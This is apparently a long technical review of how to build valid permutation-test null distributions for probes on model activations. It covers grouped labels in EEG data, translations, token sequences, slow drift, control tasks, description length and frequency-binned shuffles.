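Braun argues that the labels are exchangeable under the null hypothesis and that this justifies the shuffles. This is true only if the text doesn't predict the label. The missing assumption is a separate condition in the paper, Requirement E, which is that without contamination, someone who sees only the text must not be able to tell the sets apart better than chance. Under this condition, "no difference" and "no excess" are equivalent, and free shuffles are valid. Randomly choosing which half of a benchmark goes into the training data satisfies the condition exactly, and commissioning new questions that closely match the old ones satisfies it approximately. For WikiMIA, the nuisance probe's accuracy was about 0.86, and Braun refused to give a verdict.

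The difference also matters outside contamination research, as in the medical probes. The rewritten correct answers tended to be longer than the wrong ones, and a classifier that used only word counts had an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.77. Shuffling the labels also breaks the link between length and correctness, so it can't rule out that a probe relies on length. On the original exam answers, word counts gave an AUROC of only 0.52, while Mishra and colleagues found a mean AUROC of 0.653 for their probes. This is better evidence of a signal beyond length than the shuffles provide, but it is well below the 0.775 they report for the rewritten textbook answers.

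### Comparing layers with one another

Braun replaces the largest excess with a weighted sum of the layers' accuracies, with weights that add up to zero. If the weights of three layers are −1, 0 and 1, the sum is the third layer's accuracy minus the first's, and the nuisance accuracy cancels out. The weights are fixed in advance, so there is no search over layers to correct for.

This statistic assumes that surface differences are equally easy to read at every depth. In simulations where they became 50% easier to read with depth, it gave false positives 72% of the time. Braun therefore estimates how their readability changes with depth by splitting the reference set in two according to a surface feature. The model has seen neither half, so Braun uses the weighted sum for this split as a baseline and subtracts it from the sum for the real comparison. This reduced the false positive rates in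 the simulations to between 3% and 8%, which is consistent with a true rate of 5% given the 40 to 60 runs per condition.

The first tests on real models compared training and validation text from the Pile, the public text collection used to train the Pythia models. The sets were well matched, with nuisance accuracies of 0.49 to 0.52, and all four tests were non-significant. A well-calibrated test should give p-values spread evenly between zero and one, but these were 0.94, 0.94, 0.96 and 1.00. The tests are not independent, since two models processed the same texts, but four values this high suggest that the test is too strict for matched sets. Splitting the reference set on a surface feature always creates some difference between the halves, even if the suspect and reference sets do not differ. Braun instead takes the non-significant results as a sign that the method behaves well.

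The best data come from Oren and colleagues, who put a random subset of the questions in PIQA, a benchmark of everyday physical reasoning, into the training data of a 1.4-billion-parameter model. Braun compared these questions with the ones they had left out.

| Copies in training data | Text the probe read | p | p allowing for uncertain baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | full record | 0.210 | 0.312 |
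| 50 | question only | 0.080 | 0.221 |
| 7 | full record | 0.0075 | 0.0745 |
| 7 | question only | 0.909 | 0.803 |

The only significant result is for seven copies, although 50 copies should leave a stronger trace. The result also depends on which random split of the reference set produced the baseline. Over eight splits, the baseline's standard deviation was 1.3 times that of the permutation null. Including both sources of variation widens the null by a factor of √(1 + 1.3²), or about 1.6. The result then falls from 2.4 standard deviations above the mean to 1.5, and Braun withdraws the finding.

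The baseline was unnecessary on this split because Oren and colleagues chose the questions at random. Free shuffles are therefore valid for any statistic, including the highest accuracy over all layers with no nuisance probe. Subtracting an estimated baseline could only add noise, and without the baseline the seven-copy result was not significant.

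## Labels shared within groups in brain recordings, token sequences and translations

Many data sets contain several examples from the same source. One patient's recording may be cut into hundreds of short segments, a text has an activation vector for every token, and a translated problem appears once in each language. Examples from one source resemble one another and often share a label, so shuffling labels among individual examples can produce the wrong null distribution.

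*A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (Zare, 2026) tests whether linear probes can predict diagnoses from the activations of neural networks pretrained on large collections of EEG, recordings of the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. The networks turn each four-second segment of a recording into a vector. For the largest network, REVE, this vector has up to 38,912 dimensions (4 × 512 for each of 19 electrodes). One data set covers 36 people with Alzheimer's disease, 23 with frontotemporal dementia (FTD) and 29 healthy people. The comparison of Alzheimer's patients with healthy people uses 13,170 segments, but these come from only 65 people, and all segments from the same person share a diagnosis.

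### Two thousand segments from twenty people

Suppose ten patients and ten healthy people contribute 100 segments each. A probe has learned nothing about the disease, but it gives all of a person's segments the same prediction. It labels nine people as patients and by luck gets 13 of the 20 people right, so its accuracy is 0.65. To keep the arithmetic simple, the researcher keeps the predictions fixed and shuffles only the labels.

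| What the researcher shuffles | Standard deviation of shuffled accuracy | Distance of 0.65 from the mean | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 segment labels | 0.011 | 13 standard deviations | practically zero |
| 20 people's labels | 0.114 | 1.3 standard deviations | 0.18 |

The second row is correct because the probe had only 20 chances to guess right by luck. Shuffling labels across segments gives every person a mixture of both labels, so a probe that predicts the same label for all of a person's segments is always right on about half of them. The shuffled accuracies therefore stay much closer to 50% than an uninformed probe's accuracy on the real labels would.

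With shuffled segments, any accuracy above about 0.52 is significant at the 0.05 level. The probe in the example exceeds this whenever it gets at least 11 people right. It labels nine people as patients, and ten actually are, so the number it gets right is always odd. That number is 11 or more exactly half the time, so the test has a false positive rate of 50%. Cutting each recording into 1,000 segments instead of 100 would put the same 0.65 more than 40 standard deviations from the mean, even though the number of people would not change.

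Real probes rarely give all of a person's segments the same prediction. Let ρ be the correlation between two segments from the same person in whether the probe gets them right, and m the number of segments per person. The true variance of the accuracy is about 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent segments. In the example, ρ is 1 and the factor is 100, so the standard deviation is ten times as large. Even if ρ is 0.1, the factor is 10.9, and a test at the 0.05 level that shuffles segments gives a false positive about 31% of the time.

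The number of people also limits how low p can go. With six patients and six healthy people, there are 924 ways to assign the diagnoses. As with the eight prompts, a refitted probe gets the same score when the two classes swap names, so the lowest possible p is 2/924, or 0.002. With three patients and three healthy people, there are only 20 assignments, and the lowest possible p is 0.10. A study that small can't reach significance with this test, however many hours of recording it has.

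### Shuffling diagnoses and shuffling seizures

For the diagnoses, Zare shuffled the labels across people, gave each person's shuffled label to all of their segments and refitted the probe. The CHB-MIT data set contains recordings of 23 children with epilepsy, and the probe predicts whether a segment falls within a seizure. Every child has both kinds of segment, with three non-seizure segments for every seizure segment, so Zare shuffled these labels separately within each child.

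These two schemes follow the general rule that the researcher should shuffle whole groups if the label is constant within each group, and shuffle inside each group if it varies. Shuffling the seizure labels across all children would give some children a higher share of seizure segments than others, which never happens with the true labels. For the same reason, if each topic is balanced between true and false statements, the researcher should shuffle labels inside each topic.

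*Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking* (2026), which concerns brain responses to natural stimuli, argues that every permutation procedure contains assumptions about the null hypothesis, although researchers often describe permutation tests as assumption-free. When labels are shared within groups, the assumption is about which labels could have been swapped.

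Zare ran 100 shuffles for each test, with these AUROCs:

| Task | Network | Real AUROC | Shuffled AUROC, mean ± SD | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure or not | REVE | 0.793 | 0.502 ± 0.010 | 0.0099 |
| Alzheimer's or healthy | BIOT | 0.836 | 0.503 ± 0.073 | 0.0099 |
| Alzheimer's or healthy | REVE, averaged per person | 0.860 | 0.507 ± 0.114 | 0.0099 |
| Alzheimer's or FTD | BIOT | 0.687 | 0.498 ± 0.090 | 0.0198 |
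| Alzheimer's or FTD | REVE, averaged per person | 0.670 | 0.517 ± 0.106 | 0.0990 |
| All three diagnoses | REVE, averaged per person | 0.805 | 0.490 ± 0.068 | 0.0099 |

The null distributions for the diagnoses are roughly ten times as wide as the one for seizures, as in the invented example. BIOT's vectors have 256 dimensions and REVE's have 38,912, but their null distributions have similar widths. The width evidently depends much more on the number of people than on the number of dimensions.

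The choice of shuffle matters most for Alzheimer's and FTD. BIOT's AUROC of 0.687 is 2.1 standard deviations above the shuffled mean. Shuffling the 11,267 segments individually would have given a standard deviation of about 0.006, which would have put the same score more than 30 standard deviations above the mean and made even an AUROC of 0.51 significant.

With 100 shuffles, the p-values for this comparison are uncertain. One shuffle reached BIOT's score, so the true p-value could be as high as 0.054. Nine reached REVE's, so the true p-value could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.16. No result in the table would be significant at the 0.05 level after a Bonferroni correction for the six tests, because the lowest p-value possible with 100 shuffles would become 0.059.

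Zare also reused the original folds for every shuffle, although those folds balance only the true diagnoses. This probably widens the null distribution a little and makes the test slightly too strict.

The permutation tests for REVE's diagnoses don't cover its main results, such as the AUROC of 0.767 for Alzheimer's against FTD, which has no permutation test. Zare averaged each person's vectors before fitting the tested probes, whereas the main analysis scored individual segments.

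According to Zare, the tests show that the probes' performance depends on the labels, but do not compare networks or rule out every confound or leak between training and test data. For example, BIOT's AUROC of 0.836 for Alzheimer's is clearly above the shuffled scores, but almost the same as the 0.835 reached by a probe on conventional EEG measurements, such as the power in different frequency bands.

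### When each class has only one group

Zare also trained probes to predict which data set a recording came from. One class consisted of the 88 people described above, and the other of 1,187 recordings from CAUEEG, a Korean hospital collection. The AUROC was 1.000 for all five networks, and the averages over 20 shuffles were between 0.488 and 0.506.

The shuffles show that recordings from these two collections differ, but not why, because the equipment, processing, patients and country also differ between the collections. If the claim were about differences between countries, the country would be the group, and each class would have only one group. There would then be only two possible labellings, both with the same score, so p would be 1. Zare therefore claims only that the activations identify the data set.

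A researcher also has to know which examples belong together. CAUEEG contains 1,379 recordings of 1,155 patients, but the public release doesn't identify the patients, so labels can't be shuffled by patient. Shuffling them by recording would ignore that some patients have several recordings. Zare reports no permutation test for the diagnoses in this collection.

### Folds that keep people together

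Many researchers already keep each person's data entirely in either the training set or the test set. This is necessary to control what the probe can learn about the test examples, but it doesn't make shuffling segments valid, because the shuffle still determines how much chance variation the null distribution includes.

Suppose the activations of the 20 people identify each person perfectly but contain no information about disease. With thousands of dimensions, a linear probe can learn any assignment of diagnoses to 20 people. The researcher refits the probe for each shuffle and gets roughly the following scores.

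| | Segments shuffled | People shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Folds divide each person's segments | real score near 100%, shuffled scores near 50% | real and shuffled scores near 100% |
| Folds keep each person together | real score 50% ± 11 points, shuffled scores 50% ± 1 point | real and shuffled scores 50% ± 11 points |

When the folds split each person's segments between training and test sets, the probe can identify who a test segment came from and output the diagnosis that person had in training. If the diagnoses are shuffled across individual segments, a person's segments no longer share a label, so this stops working and the real score always looks significant. Shuffling diagnoses across whole people avoids that false alarm, but the test still couldn't detect a real sign of disease, because the real and shuffled scores are all near 100%. Keeping each person's segments in the same fold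 prevents the probe from using identity this way, but the test is valid only if the diagnoses are also shuffled across people.

### Eleven translations of each problem

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026) studied an intervention that removes directions associated with language from a model's activations, meant to improve its mathematical reasoning across languages. They used probes to test whether the language could still be identified from the edited activations. Their data were 250 school mathematics problems, each in 11 languages, which gives 2,750 activation vectors per layer.

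They used five folds and kept all translations of a problem in the same fold. On unedited activations, the probes identified the language with an accuracy of 1.000 in all four models. After the intervention, newly fitted probes still had an accuracy of at least 0.997. To estimate chance accuracy, they shuffled all 2,750 language labels together, five times for each layer they measured. In the layers they focused on, the average accuracy with shuffled labels was between 0.086 and 0.093, close to the expected 1/11 (0.091).

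The language varies within each problem, so the rule calls for shuffling the 11 language labels among the translations of each problem. A global shuffle can give one problem two texts labelled French and none labelled German, even when different problems are in different folds.

In this design, a global shuffle tends to make the null distribution too wide, whereas shuffling segments in the EEG example made it too narrow. Suppose there are 100 problems, each in two languages. For 80 of them, the probe gives both translations the same answer, so it gets exactly one right. For each of the other 20, it gets both translations right or both wrong, so only these problems can move its accuracy away from 50%. If it gets both right in 15 of the 20, its accuracy is 55%. Shuffling within problems gives p = 0.02. A global shuffle also varies the score on the 80 problems where it should stay at 50%, which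 raises p to about 0.10.

The difference between the two shuffles hardly matters for the probes that Punglia and colleagues fitted, because their accuracy of 1.000 is far above what either shuffle could produce. They call the shuffled accuracy "an empirical chance reference" and report no p-value, which could not have been below 1/6 with five shuffles.

The choice could also matter for their test of probes fitted to unedited activations and applied to edited ones, where accuracy fell to 0.243 in one model, Qwen3-8B. To test whether such a probe still beats chance, a researcher would keep it fixed and shuffle the test labels within each problem. If the edit had made the probe give all 11 translations of a problem the same answer, it would score exactly 1/11 on the true labels and on every shuffle within problems. Global shuffles would give scores scattered around 1/11.

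### Moving a whole sequence of labels

Shuffling within a group assumes that its members are interchangeable, which is often false for the tokens of a text. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) used probes on small networks trained to keep track of a state while reading a sequence of 40 symbols. The label at each position depends on all the symbols so far. In the first of three tasks, the label is the parity of the bits (whether the number of ones is odd or even). In the second, it is the number of open brackets, up to ten. In the third, the symbols are instructions for rearranging three objects, and the label is the current arrangement, one of six.

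Jiang split the data by sequence before pooling the positions, so no test sequence had positions in the training set. For the shuffled control, Jiang moved each sequence's 40 labels together to another sequence, keeping them in order.

In a bracket sequence, each label is the number of brackets open at that position. The first bracket always opens, so the first label is always 1, and each later label differs from the previous one by exactly one. Shuffling the labels within a sequence would create larger jumps, such as from two open brackets to seven, and would remove the connection between a label and its position. Moving all of a sequence's labels together to another sequence preserves the single steps and the connection to position. This is valid because the sequences are independent, have equal lengths and come from the same random process.

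| Task | Possible labels | Guessing from position alone | Shuffled probes | Real probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 2 | 0.500 | 0.498–0.502 | 0.9997 or higher |
| Open brackets | 11 | 0.242 | 0.242–0.243 | 1.000 |
| Arrangement of three objects | 6 | 0.177 | 0.175–0.179 | 0.938 or higher |

With 11 possible labels, a uniform guess is right 9% of the time, but the shuffled probes for open brackets reach 24%. They can do this by using only the position in the sequence, without information about the particular brackets. If Jiang had shuffled all labels individually, the best strategy would have been to always guess the most common label overall, which is right less often than guessing the most common label at each position. A probe that used only the position could then have looked significant.

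Labels within some sequences can be shuffled individually. If the bits in the parity task are independent coin tosses, the running parities are also independent of one another, even though each is calculated from the last, so shuffling them individually would give the same null distribution as moving whole sequences. The numbers of open brackets at successive tokens are not independent, so they still have to be moved as whole sequences.

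Jiang used ten shuffles and three training runs of the networks. Ten shuffles can't give a p-value below 0.09, so the evidence is the large difference between the real and shuffled accuracies.

### Slow drift

Unrelated quantities can appear correlated if both change slowly. The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* describes a satirical 2021 study in which Guido Meijer found that 70% of neurons in the mouse brain correlated with cryptocurrency prices. In a more realistic example from the article, a mouse sees stimuli on its left or right, and the more likely side changes about every 100 trials. If the electrode moves and loses a neuron after the first 100 trials, that neuron's recorded activity will change when the likely side first changes, regardless of how the neuron actually fires.

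In *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, Harris (2020) simulated ten neurons whose activity drifted over 200 trials, and a behaviour that also changed slowly but was independent of the neurons. A standard regression test found a significant relationship between them in every one of 1,000 simulations. Cross-validation still gave false positive rates of up to 100%. One reason is that held-out trials can lie close in time to training trials, so the same drift affects both.

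Shuffling individual time points doesn't solve the problem either, since it destroys the slow changes in the labels. The correlation between two long independent random walks has a standard deviation of about 0.49, but shuffling 200 points of one walk gives a standard deviation of only 0.07. *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks* (2026) applies such a shuffle to 300 pairs of walks to measure how badly it fails. As a valid control, it uses the steps of the walks, which can be shuffled because they are independent.

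Harris recommends three other ways of generating the null distribution:

- **New label sequences.** If the experimenter generated the labels at random, the researcher can generate more with the same rule and refit the probe to each. This is a randomization test in the sense of Fisher's tea experiment. It is valid however strongly the recordings drift.
- **Labels from other sessions.** The researcher pairs each session's recording with the whole label sequence of another session. Harris asks for at least five sessions, which allow 120 pairings and a lowest p of 0.008.
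- **Shifted labels.** With a single session, the researcher can compare the real alignment of labels and recordings with alignments a few trials earlier or later.

The shift test requires one of the two series to be stationary, meaning its statistical behaviour doesn't depend on the time since the session began. In Harris's simulation, the probe predicted the labels of the middle 162 trials, first from activity in the same trials and then from activity up to 19 trials earlier or later. The p-value is m/(N + 1), where N is the largest shift and m is the number of alignments, including the real one, that score at least as well as the real one. For N = 19, the real alignment must beat all 38 others to reach p = 0.05.

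Dividing by N + 1 rather than by the 2N + 1 alignments makes the test cautious. It gave false positives in fewer than 3% of simulations and still detected real relationships in 89% to 100%. *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series* (2020) extends the method to data of any type, including category labels. According to the same paper, dividing by 2N + 1 doubles the power but is only approximately valid, and only when N is large.

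Some researchers shift the labels circularly, moving those pushed off the end to the beginning. This avoids discarding trials, but it joins the end of the session to its start, which can create a sudden jump that the original labels don't have. Circular shifts were among the methods with false positive rates of up to 100% in Harris's simulations.

For language models, Jiang exchanged whole label sequences between documents, which corresponds to exchanging them between recording sessions. A researcher with a single long document, testing for example whether activations reveal which character is speaking, would have to shift the labels instead. Shifting requires the activations to be roughly stationary, so it would make sense to leave out the first few tokens, where activations often differ from the rest of the text.

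Drift also affects Zare's seizure probe. A one-minute seizure fills 15 consecutive segments, and shuffling labels within each child scatters that seizure's labels among the child's other segments. The null standard deviation of 0.010 is therefore probably too small. A better null would keep each seizure's labels together and move them to another time in the same recording.

The result would very likely still hold after this change. In the most extreme case, slow drift would make each child's AUROC either 0 or 1 at random. If the 23 children's scores were independent, their average would have a standard deviation of 0.104, and the real AUROC of 0.793 would still be 2.8 standard deviations above 0.5.

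## Word categories, and random labels that a probe can still learn

If the word "run" occurs 60 times in a text, a probe gets 60 examples that resemble one another, like the EEG segments of one patient. If most of them are verbs, the probe can learn to recognise "run" and label it a verb, even if the network doesn't represent parts of speech. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe can memorise about individual words.

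### One random tag per word

Their main example was part-of-speech tagging with 45 tags on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of parsed English text. The activations came from the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018. To make the control task, they drew one random tag for each distinct word and used it for every occurrence of that word. If they drew the adjective tag for "run", it counted as an adjective in every sentence. They drew tags at the same frequencies as in the real task, so both tasks had about the same mix of tags.

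ELMo cannot have learned these tags, because they have nothing to do with English. The probe can still learn them if it can identify the word from the activations. Control accuracy is at most the share of test tokens whose word also occurs in the training set, plus whatever the probe gets right by chance on the others. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

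| Probe | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 93.2% | 4.2 |
| Linear, at most 10 directions | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger probes gain 0.1 points on the real tags and more than 20 points on the control tags. Hewitt and Liang conclude that the small gain on the real task may come from the probe's capacity. Stanford NLP's *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, a blog post about the same work, illustrates this with a camera. A network trained on a camera's pictures can classify images, but nobody would say that the camera has learned to classify them.

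A linear probe with 45 outputs can use up to 44 directions. In the table, restricting it to ten lowers accuracy by 0.2 points on the real tags and 7.2 on the control tags, so part of speech takes up few directions compared with word identity. Training on fewer sentences also raised selectivity in the tagging task. Dropout, which randomly switches off some of the probe's inputs during training, was the usual way of restraining such probes, but it did not reliably raise selectivity.

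### How a shuffle differs

A free shuffle reassigns the tags of individual tokens. The 60 occurrences of "run" then have a mixture of tags, in roughly the same proportions as the whole corpus, so recognising the word doesn't help the probe predict the tag. A large enough probe can fit the shuffled training tags perfectly, but no probe can be expected to do better on held-out tokens than always guessing the most common tag.

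If the most common tag covers 15% of tokens, the linear probe and the probe with 1,000 hidden units would both score about 15% or less on shuffled tags. Both would score more than 80 points higher on the real tags than on any shuffle, so they would get the same p-value. The shuffle tests whether the tags are associated with the activations, which would be true even if the activations contained only the identity of the word. It doesn't measure memorisation, which is how the two probes differ in the control task.

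A control task assigns labels to whole groups, as in the EEG example, but the groups are words instead of people. Every occurrence of a word gets the same label, and the training and test sets share the same words. When the two sets shared the same people in the EEG example, the real and shuffled scores were both near 100%. The same remedy works here. If all occurrences of each word are on the same side of the split, control accuracy falls to chance.

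Selectivity can be negative for a probe that would easily pass a permutation test. Hewitt and Liang also trained probes to find the word on which each word depends grammatically. In the control version, each word type always points to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control task. Shuffling the real answers would almost certainly have given the lowest possible p-value, because no probe could guess 92% of them correctly. The probe's answers are clearly related to grammar, but the same kind of probe learns arbitrary rules equally well.

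### Shuffles reported as control tasks

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, explains that a control task assigns random labels to inputs to break any genuine relationship between the activations and the property. It leaves out the rule that all occurrences of a word share a label. A reader who followed this description would shuffle the labels and call the result selectivity. The probe with 1,000 hidden units would then have a "selectivity" of about 82 points instead of 4.5, and would seem to memorise almost nothing.

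In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) use both kinds of control and report both as selectivity. They had two language models solve problems step by step and saved the activations at every token of the solution. They copied each activation vector into a second run, in which the model had to answer immediately. Their probes predict whether the copied vector makes the model answer correctly. Vectors from early in a solution lead to correct answers more often than later ones, so a probe might score well from the token's position alone.

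Their first control gives all tokens at the same position one fixed random label. This is a control task with positions in place of words. The second shuffles the real labels among the tokens at the same position, which keeps each position's success rate. That is a restricted shuffle. The AUROCs, averaged over 25 tasks, were:

| Model | Real labels | One random label per position | Shuffle within positions |
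|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B, layer 29 | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, layer 25 | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 |

The score of 0.615 indicates how well the probe can recover positions and memorise a label for each. The score to expect when the label depends only on position is 0.552, so this is the better chance level for the question the probes are meant to answer. Subtracting 0.552 from 0.836 gives a useful measure of how far the probe exceeds chance, but does not measure memorisation.

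Mehrafarin and Konstas report that the difference from the within-position shuffle is positive for all 50 probes. For one of them, Qwen's probe on questions about causal judgement, the real AUROC is 0.524 and the difference is 0.042, so the shuffled probe scored 0.482. Much of this "selectivity" comes from the shuffled probe happening to score below 0.5. The real AUROC also had a standard deviation of 0.053 across folds. Repeated shuffles would show how often a difference of 0.042 arises by chance. Each shuffle would have to move all of a solution's labels together, as Jiang did with bracket sequences, and this would only work between solutions of similar length.

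Two papers are too few to show how common the confusion is. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) follows the original procedure and assigns one random tag to each distinct word in its data.

### Objections to control tasks

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel and colleagues (2020) agree that probes need controlled baselines, but object that the control task gives each word a single, random tag. Real tags depend on context, so "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb. Because the control tags are random, nothing learned about one word helps predict another's tag. The best model for a control task therefore memorises the tag of every word it has seen and guesses the most frequent tag for the rest. Pimentel and colleagues doubt that a task so trivial and so unlike natural language is a good baseline for a linguistic one.

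Another objection is that control accuracy, and therefore selectivity, depends on the layer as well as the probe. Hewitt and Liang attribute control accuracy to the probe, but the same linear probe has a control accuracy of 71% on ELMo's first layer and about 65% on its second (a real accuracy of 96.6% minus a selectivity of 31.4). Since the probe's design is the same, the difference must come from the activations. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is harder to read in the second layer.

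*Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports this problem with a prompt-based probe. The probe scored 74.48% on a control task for parts of speech, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. That gap would make it the least selective of the probes compared, but another experiment in the paper pointed to the opposite conclusion. To resolve the contradiction, the paper questions the assumption that a representation can't help a probe learn random tags. A network that makes word identity easy to read makes any task based on word identity easier.

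### Counting bits

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) offers an alternative that also measures how hard it is to extract the labels with a probe. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send the labels to Bob in as few bits as possible. If a probe assigns probability p(y | h) to an example's correct label y given its activation h, a good code needs −log₂ p(y | h) bits to send that label, so a better probe makes the message shorter.

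Bob doesn't have the trained probe, so the message also has to pay for it. One way to do this is to send the labels in portions. Alice and Bob train the same probe on the portions sent so far and use it to encode the next one. The total is

L = −Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | hᵢ, labels already sent).

A probe that needs many examples before it predicts well has a long description length, even if its final accuracy is excellent.

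For example, a dataset might have 100,000 tokens, with 10,000 distinct words and 45 equally common tags. Without any information about a token, encoding its tag takes log₂ 45, or about 5.5 bits.

- Shuffled tags are unpredictable throughout, so they cost about 549,000 bits in total.
- Control tags cost 5.5 bits the first time each word appears and, for a perfect memoriser, almost nothing after that. The total is at least 55,000 bits.
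- Real tags can cost less than this, because a network that represents parts of speech lets the probe predict the tag of a word it has never seen.

Even if a probe's accuracy at the end of training were nearly the same for the control tags and the real ones, the description lengths would still differ. Voita and Titov used Hewitt and Liang's data and code, and their main results are for the probe with two hidden layers in its default setting, which has a selectivity of only 4.2. They argue that description length, unlike accuracy, gives sensible results without careful tuning of the probe. Description length can also serve as the score in a permutation test, with shorter lengths counting as higher scores.

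### WordNet categories in the output weights of Pythia

In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied when during training a language model's output layer becomes organised by meaning. They probed the layer for categories of meaning and used shuffles that take account of word frequency and other properties. The layer has one weight vector for each token in the vocabulary, and the model multiplies that vector by the final activations to score the token as the next one. The probes therefore read weights instead of activations, but the statistics are the same.

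The categories come from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, such as nouns for animals. He and colleagues used the 35 categories with at least 20 suitable tokens. They ran these probes mainly on Pythia-160M, a small model with 768 dimensions and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Its developers released checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at many stages of training. At each of 32 checkpoints, He and colleagues trained a separate logistic probe for each category on two-thirds of the tokens and tested it on the rest. They scored the probes by balanced accuracy, for which 0.5 is chance.

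The median accuracy across categories rose from 0.499 before training to 0.874 at the end, after 143,000 steps. All 35 categories had become decodable by step 1,000. A category counted as decodable if its accuracy was at least 0.55 and at least 0.05 above its starting value for three checkpoints in a row.

Word meaning isn't the only possible explanation, because tokens in a category may also be similar in frequency or length. He and colleagues therefore used three controls:

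- **Metadata only.** A probe gets no output weights, only six properties of the token: its frequency in a separate text sample, its length, the norm (length) of its weight vector, whether it begins with a space, whether it is a special token, and a rough class such as lowercase word or punctuation.
- **Matched random categories.** They sort the tokens into bins by these properties and replace each token of the category with a random one from the same bin. If a bin has no suitable token, they relax the match.
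- **Shuffles within bins.** The category labels move only among tokens in the same bin.

The metadata probe predicted some categories well early in training, but from step 512 the median probe on the output weights did better. At that step, the probes for 33 of the 35 categories also scored above the 95th percentile of both sets of random scores, and by step 1,000 all 35 did. At the end of training, the median accuracy was 0.272 above the median threshold, which must have been about 0.60.

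### What a shuffle within bins tests

The null hypothesis is that, among tokens in the same bin, category membership is unrelated to the weight vectors. Membership may still be related to frequency, length and the other binned properties, because every shuffle preserves those relations. Braun's contamination test would have needed this kind of shuffle to account for differences in the text.

If bin b contains n_b tokens, of which m_b belong to the category, there are C(n_b, m_b) ways to place the labels in it, and the number of possible shuffles is the product of these counts over all bins. Choosing m_b random tokens from each bin to form a new category is equivalent to shuffling the labels within bins. The second and third controls are therefore nearly identical, apart from the relaxed matches, and passing both is not much more informative than passing one of them with 40 shuffles.

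He and colleagues do not give the widths of their bins, which matter because tokens in a wide bin can still differ in the property the bin is meant to hold constant. Suppose the weights encode only frequency, and the chance of belonging to a small category rises in proportion to a token's frequency rank. A probe that reads frequency then has an AUROC of 2/3 for the true labels. With k equally large frequency bins, the average AUROC for shuffled labels is 2/3 − 1/(6k²).

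| Frequency bins | AUROC, real labels | Mean AUROC, shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (free shuffle) | 0.667 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.625 |
| 5 | 0.667 | 0.660 |
| 10 | 0.667 | 0.665 |

Two bins remove three-quarters of the false signal. The remaining 0.042 is about 1.5 standard deviations for a category with 93 test tokens, the average in this study, but it would be five standard deviations for one with 1,000, so more data make a test with coarse bins more likely to give a false positive. The metadata probe helps because it uses the exact values of the properties. Comparing a probe that has the metadata with one that has both metadata and weights would be better still, since a score above the metadata baseline doesn't prove that the weights add anything to the metadata.

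Narrow bins cause the opposite problem. If a bin has n_b tokens, m_b of them in the category, a shuffle returns an average of m_b²/n_b category labels to tokens that already had them. With three category tokens and one other token, that is 9/4 of the three labels, so the shuffled probes partly learn the real category. If a bin contains only one kind of label, shuffling it changes nothing. The test remains valid but loses power, and if every bin has only one kind of label, p is 1. The overlap between real and shuffled labels is probably small in this study because each category has tens of thousands of tokens outside it.

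### Twenty shuffles and a relaxed threshold

With 20 shuffles, p can't fall below 0.048, so no single category could be significant after a Bonferroni correction for 35 categories. That would require at least 699 shuffles.

The 95th percentile of 20 scores is also a weaker criterion than p ≤ 0.05. He and colleagues interpolate between the two highest shuffled scores, which puts the threshold just above the second-highest. A probe that has learned nothing will exceed it about 9% of the time. That is nearly double the false-positive rate of requiring the probe to beat all 20 shuffles, though they describe their criterion as "slightly less strict". Requiring the probe to pass against both sets of 20 lowers the rate to about 6% if the two sets have the same distribution.

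At 6%, about two of the 35 categories would pass by luck at any given checkpoint. The 33 that passed at step 512 are therefore strong evidence that the output weights contain information about categories in general, but we can't be very confident that any particular category didn't pass by luck.

### "dog" and "Dog"

Each token in this study is a single example, but memorising words could still help a probe, because the vocabulary has separate tokens for variants such as "dog" and "Dog", with and without a leading space. In the original split, 37% of the category tokens in the test sets had a variant of the same word in the training set. A probe that learned the vector for "dog" could classify "Dog" correctly without learning any general feature of animal words.

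The shuffles don't reproduce this advantage, which tends to make the shuffled scores too low. Variants of a word differ in capitals and spacing, so they usually fall into different bins, and a shuffle may put "Dog" in a category and leave "dog" out, even though the two share a real label.

He and colleagues reran the probes with all variants of a word on the same side of the split. The final median fell from 0.874 to 0.841. WordNet's noun.relation category, which has 24 tokens from only 14 words, fell to 0.500 at every checkpoint, the score of a probe that never assigns a token to the category. It had passed both sets of random controls in the original split, so its success there must have come entirely from having variants of the same word on both sides.

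The other 34 categories still became decodable by step 1,000, and 33 of the 35 had their largest gain between steps 128 and 1,000, as before. Thirty-two categories passed at step 512 and 34 from step 1,000 onwards, but these counts use thresholds from the original split, because He and colleagues didn't repeat the shuffles or the metadata probe for the new one. A matching null would give all of a word's variants the same shuffled label, and would swap labels only between words with the same kinds of variants and similar frequencies. The timing was similar in the larger Pythia-1B, but they ran none of the three controls on it.

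It is also unclear how specific the surviving information is. Each probe separates one category from all other tokens, including numbers, punctuation and word fragments. A probe for verbs of motion could do well by recognising verbs, and part of speech is not among the binned properties. Shuffling labels only among the verb categories would test whether the weights distinguish one kind of verb from another.

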